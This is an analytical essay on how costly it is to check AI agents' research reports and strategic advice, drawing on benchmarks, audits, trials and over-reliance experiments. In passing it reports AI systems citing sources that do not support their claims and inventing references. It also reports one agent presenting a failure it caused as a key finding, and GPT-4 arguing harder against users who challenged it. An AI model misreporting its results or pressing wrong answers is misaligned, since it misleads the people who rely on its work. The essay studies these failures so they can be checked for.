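|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the sources exist | 60 claims, 1 minute each | 1 hour |
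| Compare the claims with the sources | 60 claims, 5 minutes each | 5 hours |
| Judge the sources' reliability | 60 claims, 2 minutes each | 2 hours |
| Look for omitted evidence | Half of the ten-hour search | 5 hours |
| Test the conclusion | One careful reading | 1 hour |

Checking the citations takes eight hours, a checking ratio of 0.5. Searching for omissions and reading the argument bring the total to 14 hours and the ratio to 0.88. At that ratio, if bad reports have to be redone from scratch, the agent saves time only when more than 88% of its reports are good enough to keep. Repeating the whole search would bring the total to 19 hours, longer than writing the report takes. That total is slightly too high, because the checker would come across many of the cited sources again, but anyone willing to do this much work might as well write their own report and compare the two.

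The result depends heavily on the assumed eight minutes per claim. At three minutes, which might be realistic for a specialist who knows most of the sources, the total is nine hours and the ratio is 0.56. At 15 minutes, the total is 21 hours and the ratio is 1.3.

Sending the report back to the agent for corrections may undo some of the work of checking it. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's deep-research agent lost seven supported claims and 11 citations on average when it revised a report. The checker would have to recheck passages that were right in the first draft.

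Checking a random 15 of the 60 claims would take two hours instead of eight. It gives an unbiased estimate of the share of claims that are wrong, which is useful for choosing between two agents, but it doesn't show that the report is free of errors. If three claims are wrong, the sample misses all three 41% of the time, and a sample that finds one can still miss the others. The decision may also rest on a single figure, and then whether that figure is right matters much more than the average error rate. Sampling the report's claims also can't reveal what the report leaves out.

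### Does a checker have to retrace the work?

Yebo Feng and Yang Liu argue in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that expensive checking is built into delegated research. ("Vibe researching" means that a scientist directs agents in plain language and leaves them most of the reading, coding and drafting.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once there is a plan, the effort of producing a piece of work grows with its length, and the AI model makes most of that effort.
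2. A person checking the work has to form a picture of what it should do, trace each step against that picture and decide which deviations matter.
3. This effort grows with the length of the work and also with the depth of its reasoning, because a checker who skips a level can miss errors that build on one another.
4. Someone who does the work personally gains the same understanding along the way.

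Feng and Liu conclude that the researcher does nearly as much thinking as they would without the agent, and that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify. They offer no measurements to support this, and they say the field still needs controlled experiments.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is false for a lot of work. Freivalds' method checks a matrix product without redoing the multiplication, and a test suite can reject a program that nobody has read. Feng and Liu say their example, a 200-line script, takes more focused effort to review than to write. That may be true for someone reading it line by line, but if the script has to reproduce a known result, running it is a much faster way to find out that it doesn't.

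The argument applies only partly to research reports. A checker has to follow the agent's reasoning to judge the conclusion, but can confirm the date of a regulator's decision without knowing why the agent looked it up. Checking citations takes long because there are so many of them. Looking for omissions is also slow, since the checker has to search beyond the report, and understanding the agent's reasoning perfectly won't reveal a study that the agent never found. Feng and Liu are therefore roughly right about literature surveys, but mostly for reasons other than the one they give.

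The difference predicts which research tasks are easier to check. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize three ten-page documents. By hand, this might take an hour of reading and an hour of writing. The documents certainly exist, and the person who chose them presumably trusts them. If the summary makes 15 claims and each takes two minutes to find in the documents, checking takes half an hour and the ratio is 0.25.

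Looking for omissions means reading all 30 pages, which adds an hour and raises the ratio to 0.75. That is still high, but the checker is done after 30 pages, whereas someone checking an open-ended survey can never be sure of having finished. Someone who has already read the documents can skip most of that hour. The whole check then takes about 30 minutes, compared with 14 hours for the survey, and there is no risk of a missing source.

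The claim about which tasks are most worth delegating holds only if we ignore the effort of checking the results. Carlini's C compiler was well worth delegating because test suites for it already existed, but a survey of a whole literature seldom has an equivalent.

Feng and Liu are more convincing about how researchers behave. They expect errors to enter research mainly through plausible outputs that a tired or trusting researcher only skims. Huang and colleagues' model predicts much the same even for workers who are neither tired nor too trusting.

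### How often the claims hold up

The amount of checking a report needs depends on how many errors it contains, and studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree widely about that. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tests whether the page behind each citation supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% on that test and Claude with search scored 94%. It also reports that the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks in ten fields taken from real use of Perplexity's research product. According to Harvard, a team at Perplexity built DRACO with a Harvard Business School professor, so the company was testing a market it competes in. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a reader could not verify 10–20% of the claims from their citations.

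The lowest scores come from *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC. They had 14 models write reports with citations on questions from two public benchmarks. A program extracted each cited statement and fetched the page behind it. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts. People had reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts beforehand. The table shows six of the models.

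| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking that a link works is easy, but it is a poor guide to whether the page supports the claim, which is laborious to check. Every link GPT-5.4 gave worked, but the linked pages supported fewer than half of its claims. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of supported claims, a report with 60 claims would have 14 unsupported ones. It would have 27 at the 55% average for the 11 closed models, and about four at the 94% from *DeepResearch Bench*.

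More searching made the citations worse, so the reports that looked most thorough needed the most checking. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (such as searches and page visits) two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of links that worked and the share of pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine.

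These scores probably make the agents look worse than they were. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure, which means many of the unsupported claims may have been true. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation meant for one sentence could cause three or four others to fail.

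The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues mention. Every success rate they publish is a multiple of one thirtieth, and several of those rates are impossible with 130 questions, so each model probably answered about 30. GPT-5 Mini's 1,272 cited statements would then average about 42 per report, which would make 60 claims a reasonable assumption for a long one.

Missing evidence is much harder to score. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the cited passage and then checks the reliability of the source. Even those checks would not reveal what a report leaves out. *DeepResearch Bench* says it is almost impossible to establish a definitive standard answer to a complex research question. A benchmark can score completeness against a list of points that a good report should contain, but the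 list will omit any study that the people who compiled it didn't know about.

Timings are scarcer than accuracy scores, though they would be more useful here. Onweller and colleagues don't report how long their human reviewers took. The closest measurement is the 109 minutes that Patwardhan and colleagues recorded for professionals ranking office work, but those graders didn't have to trace claims to sources. Zeng and colleagues counted tool calls for questions with one short answer, and *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that such tests don't carry over to long reports with many claims. Until someone times people doing all five checks on real reports, any checking ratio is an estimate.

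### Epoch AI's test on its own work

All the models in these studies are now out of date. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he says its weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are probably also harder to check for, because a program can find an invented source but not a poorly chosen question.

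Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In November 2026 it gave real tasks to Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of testing in October, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. The models attempted each task once, without human help. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they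 had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their outputs if an employee had submitted them. A manager who receives such a report doesn't know which criteria it fails, so they have to check it against all of them.

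One mistake shows why citations aren't enough. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who compared the report with the data would have found that the 22% was correct. To spot the mistake, the reader would have had to ask why so many runs came back empty and then look at the settings.

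The test is small, and Epoch sets both the tasks and the standard. The test also leaves out work that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% therefore applies to the harder work that remains, and AI could presumably do a larger share of Epoch's work overall.

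### Errors found after delivery

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department was paying about 440,000 Australian dollars (US$290,000) for it. In August, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a law professor there with a book that doesn't exist. The Associated Press reported in October that the department had replaced the review with a corrected version, which disclosed the use of generative AI and removed an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

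At a minute each, confirming that the original's 141 references existed would have taken less than two and a half hours. The review passed through a large consulting firm and a government department, and either nobody did this easiest of checks or nobody did it properly. Failures of this kind are better evidence about the people who were supposed to check than about AI in auditing, since an invented book is among the easiest errors for a person or a program to find. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, instead takes them as a reason to distrust AI in auditing.

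Similar cases have followed. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that Deloitte's report for a Canadian provincial government on a shortage of nurses and doctors attributed several fake studies to real researchers. Western Australia demanded a refund from Deloitte for a document with fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five such cases that embarrassed governments.

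Faulty citations in a report can go unnoticed for a long time. A British organisation tested age-verification technology for the Australian government in a trial that cost 3.48 million Australian dollars, and the government published its report in 2025 in support of a social media ban for under-16s. About a year later, when the ban had been in force for eight months, *The Guardian* found six faulty citations in one chapter, according to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). Some of the identifiers led to no article and others led to the wrong one. The organisation admits that it used AI to rework and shorten some paragraphs, but denies that AI supplied the citations, and says it always checked that references were genuine and relevant. Most of the report rests on the organisation's own tests, so the faulty citations may not have affected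 its main findings.

Nearly all of these scandals involve invented sources, mainly because invented sources are easy to detect. Anyone can confirm that a book doesn't exist, and a journalist can explain the error in a sentence. A report that overlooked the most important study on its subject would do more damage, but a reader would have to know the field to notice the omission and then persuade others that the study mattered. Publicly reported AI errors are therefore a poor guide to how common omissions and bad inferences are.

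### arXiv's limit on submissions

The same imbalance affects institutions that judge others' work. Feng and Liu list a flood of new literature among the likely harms of research by agents. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has had to deal with such a flood. Its moderators decide whether a submission is fit to post, a much lighter check than peer review that still needs someone who knows the field.

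Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take moderators about 6,700 hours a month, the full-time work of some 42 people. In its October announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Such papers may contain no errors, so a moderator has to judge whether they add anything.

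From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to *Times Higher Education*. A limit per person can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting. The limit is easy to enforce because counting papers doesn't require judging their quality, but for the same reason it holds back a careful researcher's third paper along with a careless one's.

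## Why can strategic advice rarely be checked before it is followed?

Whether strategic advice is good depends on events that haven't happened yet, so a client can check only parts of it in advance. A research report mostly describes past events, so someone with enough time can compare it with the evidence.

Suppose an agent advises a furniture maker to close its 12 shops and sell only online. Each shop costs $400,000 a year to run, and together they bring in $9 million a year from sales after the cost of the furniture. Closing them saves $4.8 million a year, so the company gains if more than 47% of those sales move online, ignoring extra delivery costs.

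| Part of the advice | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The break-even share is 47% | Redo the sum |
| Cited facts | A rival closed its shops and grew | Read the source |
| Legal constraints | The leases allow six months' notice | Have a lawyer read the leases |
| Internal consistency | Deliveries triple, but the budget has no new vans | Read the plan closely |
| Judgement | More than 47% of sales will move online | None until the shops close |

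The first four checks might take a few days and are worth doing, because an illegal or unaffordable plan fails whatever customers do. But they can't show what share of sales will move online, which is what the client most needs to know. The company gains $2.1 million a year if 70% of sales move online and loses $1.5 million if only 30% do, and the agent's report could be identical in both cases.

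### Late results and unseen alternatives

The most obvious obstacle is delay. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) write in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that managers act on assessments that nobody can validate until long after the decision. Furniture buyers might take two years to change their habits, and by then other companies will have taken over the leases.

Even after waiting, the company never sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose total sales fall by 10% in the year after the closures. The advice may have been excellent if sales would have fallen by 20% with the shops open, but it was probably poor if they would have held steady. The company can't learn which is true even from a perfect set of accounts, because accounts record only what happened. Similarly, clients who reject advice never find out what following it would have done.

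### Luck and skill

A client can in principle judge an adviser by results, but this takes far more decisions than most people would guess.

Suppose an adviser answers one yes-or-no question a week, each unrelated to the others, and is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that someone can eventually mark every answer right or wrong. After a year, the adviser will have about 31 right answers out of 52. Flipping a coin would produce at least 31 right answers in about one year out of ten.

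To see how many decisions are enough, let n be the number of decisions. The coin's success rate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. With the usual 5% two-sided test, the client credits the adviser with skill only if the success rate is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations above 50%. (A rate equally far below 50% would suggest that the adviser is worse than a coin.) The adviser's own rate varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 0.49/√n. For the adviser to pass the test 80% of the time, 60% has to be 0.84 of those standard deviations above the threshold. The ten-point gap between 50% and 60% has to cover both distances:

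0.10 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)/√n

This gives n = 194, or nearly four years of weekly decisions. The same calculation for other success rates gives the following results.

| Adviser is right | Decisions needed | At one a week | At one a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 15 years | 196 years |
| 60% | 194 | 3.7 years | 49 years |
| 70% | 47 | 11 months | 12 years |
| 80% | 20 | 5 months | 5 years |

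Few companies make a major strategic decision every week, so the last column is more realistic. AI companies also replace their models within months, so a client who had scored one model's advice would often have to start again with the next.

The decisions also have to be independent. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. But all the forecasts concerned one share price, so they weren't independent tests of accuracy. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts would have looked better. The finding that ChatGPT made people more optimistic doesn't depend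 on the price, so it is much stronger than the finding about accuracy.

### Asking another expert

When results are slow and noisy, the client can seek a second opinion instead. This works well for checking the arithmetic and the law, but experts often disagree about the strategic judgement. The client then knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Experts often disagreed even about the finished files in OpenAI's test of office work, which are much easier to judge than a forecast.

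Agreement with experts doesn't prove that advice is right either. Csaszar and another group of colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.52 between language models' ratings of startup pitches and those of venture capitalists. Csaszar and colleagues now point out that such a correlation can't show that either was right, because both may share the same biases. If every expert thinks people will happily buy sofas online, the furniture maker has learned only what experts currently believe.

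### Is advice a credence good?

Strategic advice is what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. By contrast, a shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before buying it and the taste of a meal after eating it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Repairs and surgery are the standard examples. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones didn't need replacing, and that a patient recovers equally well from an unnecessary appendix operation. Similarly, a toothache soon after a check-up doesn't prove that the dentist missed something, because a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the check-up can start to hurt soon afterwards.

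A client who follows strategic advice can't tell whether the advice was necessary if the company does well, or whether it was wrong if the company does badly.

In another respect, advice is harder to check than a credence good. The mechanic knows whether the old brake shoes were worn, and a second mechanic could inspect them, so the buyer's problem is that the seller may lie. In the furniture shop example, even the adviser doesn't know the answer, so an honest adviser wouldn't solve the problem.

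Some advice doesn't fit the definition. A shop that asks which of two email subject lines will attract more customers can send each to half its mailing list, compare the results by the evening and repeat the test every week. People are most likely to pay for advice when the decision is large, unique and slow to show results, which is also when the advice is hardest to judge.

### Consultants and a persuasive wrong answer

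In 2023 researchers compared how consultants at Boston Consulting Group performed with and without GPT-4. In one experiment the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, which GPT-4 could do well. Those who used it finished about a quarter sooner than those who didn't, and graders scored their work over 30% higher.

For a second experiment, the researchers chose a task meant to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they were given looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4. Among those who used GPT-4 after a short introduction to using it well, 60% chose correctly, although the difference between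 the two AI groups could be due to chance. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes, and those with it finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner.

Other BCG consultants and business students then scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. On a ten-point scale, consultants without AI averaged 6.0 when they were right and 5.3 when they were wrong. After adjusting for differences between the consultants, using GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong recommendations by about 1.4 to 1.8 points, to around 7, which is higher than the average for right recommendations written without AI. The main way to assess advice in advance is to judge the quality of its argument, and here that would have favoured the wrong answers.

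This was a single task designed to make a now-obsolete model fail, so it can't show how often AI advice is wrong. A current model might well notice what was in the interviews. But graders would have difficulty even with a stronger model, because the better a model writes, the less they can tell from its writing whether it is right.

Questioning the model may not help a user check its advice. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers while solving a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. The commentator Stephen Downes fairly objects that the model was out of date, and he also doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If he is right about the case, even a problem written to test judgement can leave room for dispute, and a real company's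 problems will leave more.

### Advice to Kenyan business owners

The BCG researchers knew the right answer because they had designed the problem. A trial in Kenya instead measured what happened to real businesses. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and cybercafes. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and it answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half received business guides, which hardly anyone used. The researchers then surveyed everyone about their revenue and profits four times over two months. They could use the second group's results to estimate what would have happened without the assistant, which a single business cannot do from its own results.

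On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on business performance. The main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But according to the version published later, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made businesses that had been doing poorly do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

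The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers explain that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business, such as a car-wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

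An expert who read the advice before anyone acted on it would therefore have had little reason to expect one group to gain and the other to lose. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Their value depended on which ones the owner chose and whether those suited the business, and the owners who most needed good advice were the worst at recognising it.

The results were hard to explain even afterwards. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, but they dropped that explanation from the published version. Their current explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, so it could change too. Two months is also a short time to judge a price cut, which might lose money at first and win customers later. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*,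 has registered a similar trial in Kampala that will survey owners several times after they receive their AI mentor.

Newer models still give generic advice. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports on a study that put business dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, in 15,000 simulations. The models had to choose between two strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to assist them. They usually favoured the same fashionable strategy, though answers based on each company's details should have varied. They often did so even when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons.

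A client can partly check strategic advice without waiting for results by changing a detail that ought to matter, such as how much cash the company has, and seeing if the recommendation changes. If it never does, the agent is probably ignoring the client's situation, however tailored its explanation sounds. The advice could still be good, since one strategy might suit most companies. If the recommendation does change, the new one can still be wrong.

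### Compared with a human adviser

Human advice is just as hard to check. Rogelberg cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consultants often create only an "impression of value". Companies that follow a human strategist don't see what would have happened otherwise, and they rarely have 194 comparable decisions to judge the strategist by. It would be inconsistent to reject an agent's advice because it can't be checked and then pay a consultant for advice with the same defect, so the fair comparison is between the agent and whatever adviser the client would otherwise use.

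Without an AI assistant, many people would have no adviser at all. David Holtz, a researcher on the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that once the assistant exists, providing it costs only a few dollars per person. Otis and colleagues estimate that the stronger business owners' gains were similar to those from the most effective business training programmes, which cost far more to run. The weaker owners would have been better off without it. Holtz proposes adding human coaches, who could help these owners choose among the assistant's suggestions.

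The best evidence in AI's favour comes from forecasts with recorded outcomes. Csaszar and colleagues used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, so nobody could look up the results. Language models compared every pair and predicted which project would raise more, as did 346 experienced managers. Three investors with business degrees ranked the full list. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the people scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. With only 30 projects, the uncertainty is large (roughly 0.5 to 0.87 for the best model), but several other models also scored above 0.60.

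This result is strong evidence about forecasting, and it weakens any assumption that human judgement is the safer default. It is weaker evidence about advice. Kickstarter campaigns end within weeks, and every project's total becomes public whichever one the forecaster preferred, so two of the main obstacles to checking advice are absent. Predicting which project will raise the most money is also different from telling a founder what to change.

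Forecasts can still make advice easier to judge later. The furniture maker could ask its agent for the probability that more than 47% of shop sales will move online within two years, and record the answer. An agent can make hundreds of such forecasts for different companies at once, so it can build a track record much faster than a person. Deciding how much freedom to give an agent based on its past results is a separate problem.

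A track record is also less informative if an agent's reliability varies unpredictably between similar tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in wording or format can turn a good answer into a bad one, and that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. People's reliability varies too, but clients have had much longer to learn which kinds of question a lawyer or accountant tends to get wrong.

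Price makes the comparison more favourable to AI, at least in theory. Suppose a wrong decision costs $1 million more than a right one, and a human adviser is right 60% of the time and an agent 55%. The human's advice is then worth $50,000 more per decision, and the agent is the better choice if the human charges more than that. But the client would need to know that the gap is five percentage points. Measuring it to the same standard as before takes about 1,530 decisions from each adviser, if they advise on different ones, so in practice the client has to guess.

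AI models are also more likely than human consultants to make the same errors at the same time. If a hundred furniture makers each hire a different consultant, only some will get bad advice, but if they all ask a few models that favour the same strategy, they may all make the same mistake in the same year. Comparing average success rates would not reveal this.

### What reputation and liability provide

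Clients who can't check a consultant's advice still have some reasons to trust it. Consultants depend on references from past clients, and some professionals can lose their licence, so they have a reason to work carefully even when nobody is checking and to turn down work they can't do. A reputation built on a few noisy results is weak evidence of skill at strategy, but it is some evidence of honesty, effort and meeting deadlines, which clients can observe. Concern for reputation can also encourage conventional advice, because an adviser who fails gets less of the blame if everyone else recommends the same thing.

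A client can bring a claim against an adviser, but the adviser generally has to show only reasonable skill and care, and a careful plan can still fail. Liability therefore mostly covers the parts of advice that people can check. Deloitte repaid part of its fee for a report with invented citations, but a client whose well-argued strategy failed would have a much weaker claim.

Reputation and liability encourage consultants to be careful, but they don't reveal mistakes any sooner. An agent has no income or licence to lose, and its vendor's reputation depends on how it performs for millions of users, so one client's bankruptcy would hardly affect that reputation. If a consultant signs the agent's recommendation, the client regains most of the protection that reputation and liability provide. The consultant then bears some of the risk of advice they didn't produce, and has to decide how much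 of it to check.

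## What do people do when checking is expensive?

Many workflows end with a person who is supposed to check the agent's output before approving it. Whether they catch errors depends on how much effort the check takes. Huang and colleagues' model predicts that a rational worker will often skip a laborious check. Researchers have tested this on people, first with puzzles and later with real work.

### Five experiments with mazes

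A person over-relies on an AI when they accept a wrong answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers they accept, or 1 − d, where d is the detection rate. Earlier experiments had found that showing people the AI's explanation along with its answer did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the choice of tasks was the reason. In one of those experiments, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. The checking ratio was therefore close to 1, and the explanation did not make checking easier.

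Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because they could vary the two efforts separately. Each maze had four possible exits, only one real, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following the route.

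The five experiments had 731 participants in total.

| What the researchers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Without a route, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route clearly reduced over-reliance only in hard mazes. |
| Format of the route | A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no route. |
| Visibility of the error | When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. |
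| Pay | People accepted fewer wrong answers at 50 cents per correct maze than at one cent. |
| Value of the explanation | People put a higher price on routes that were easy to read, and on routes through hard mazes. |

These results fit the idea that people compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the task. Solving a small maze takes about as long as following a line drawn through it, so the line doesn't help. Solving a large maze takes much longer than following a line, though not much longer than following a long list of directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a choice people make by weighing effort against benefit, rather than an unavoidable bias. The effect of pay is good evidence for this, because an unavoidable bias wouldn't shrink when a right answer earns 49 cents more.

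The evidence is limited. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted that highlighting would help in medium mazes, but it didn't. Only 15 people saw the line that changed colour, and each faced about three wrong suggestions, so the true over-reliance rate could still be a few percent. The mazes were also a best case for checking, because every error was visible as a crossed wall, whereas nothing visibly marks a mistaken assumption in an agent's market analysis.

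### What makes an explanation useful

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. It hardly matters whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer. A highlighted route works like a certificate because it takes a long time to find but very little time to check.

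Most explanations of an AI's answer don't make the answer easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, which are the words of praise. Because those words are positive, the highlighting makes the wrong label look well supported. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born, because a reader can see whether the highlighted sentence in a trusted source names the town.

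An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, and one who suspects the answer is right still has to solve the problem from scratch to find out. Some explanations allow only a partial check. A route that crosses a wall is invalid, but the exit may still be reachable by another route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them does little to answer it, because the person needs the shortest routes to all three. Citations in a research report also allow only a partial check, because they don't show what the report leaves out.

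Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, then checked whether the person and AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation lets people verify the answer | Tests | Person and AI together beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also beat both, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. The apparently perfect split is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public, and deciding what counts as letting someone verify an answer takes judgement. The five successes also include the maze study itself.

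Both papers concern earlier systems. The AI in the mazes was simulated, and most of the systems in the 29 tests made a single prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Today's agents deliver whole files, so a reviewer has many more places to look for errors.

### Later tests

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. When participants had to correct every error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The effort of fixing errors therefore affects how people review, as does the effort of finding them. This matters for agents because an expert who rejects an agent's file often has to redo the work.

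In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied on it too much. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they work.

A much smaller study suggests that accepting imperfect work is sometimes sensible. In *OmniScribble* (2026), eight people made animated sketches with an AI that proposed how things should move. They accepted most proposals immediately, though five of the eight stepped in at least once. They often kept an imperfect proposal because improving it wasn't worth the wait. A slightly wrong path in a cartoon is harmless, but the same habit is a problem when the reviewer can't tell a slight flaw from a serious one without doing the check.

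A later result seems to contradict the maze findings. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, mentions in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that showing people the AI's reasoning helped them catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. In the mazes, explanations helped only when the task was hard. The results probably differ because a large maze is hard to solve but easy to check once someone has drawn the route, whereas the reasoning behind a hard question's answer is usually hard to follow too. Most of the work in research reports and strategic advice resembles the hard questions.

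### Developers who were slower but felt faster

Participants in the maze experiments stood to lose a few dollars at most. The software developers in METR's trial cared a great deal about the result, because they were working on their own projects. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

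The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

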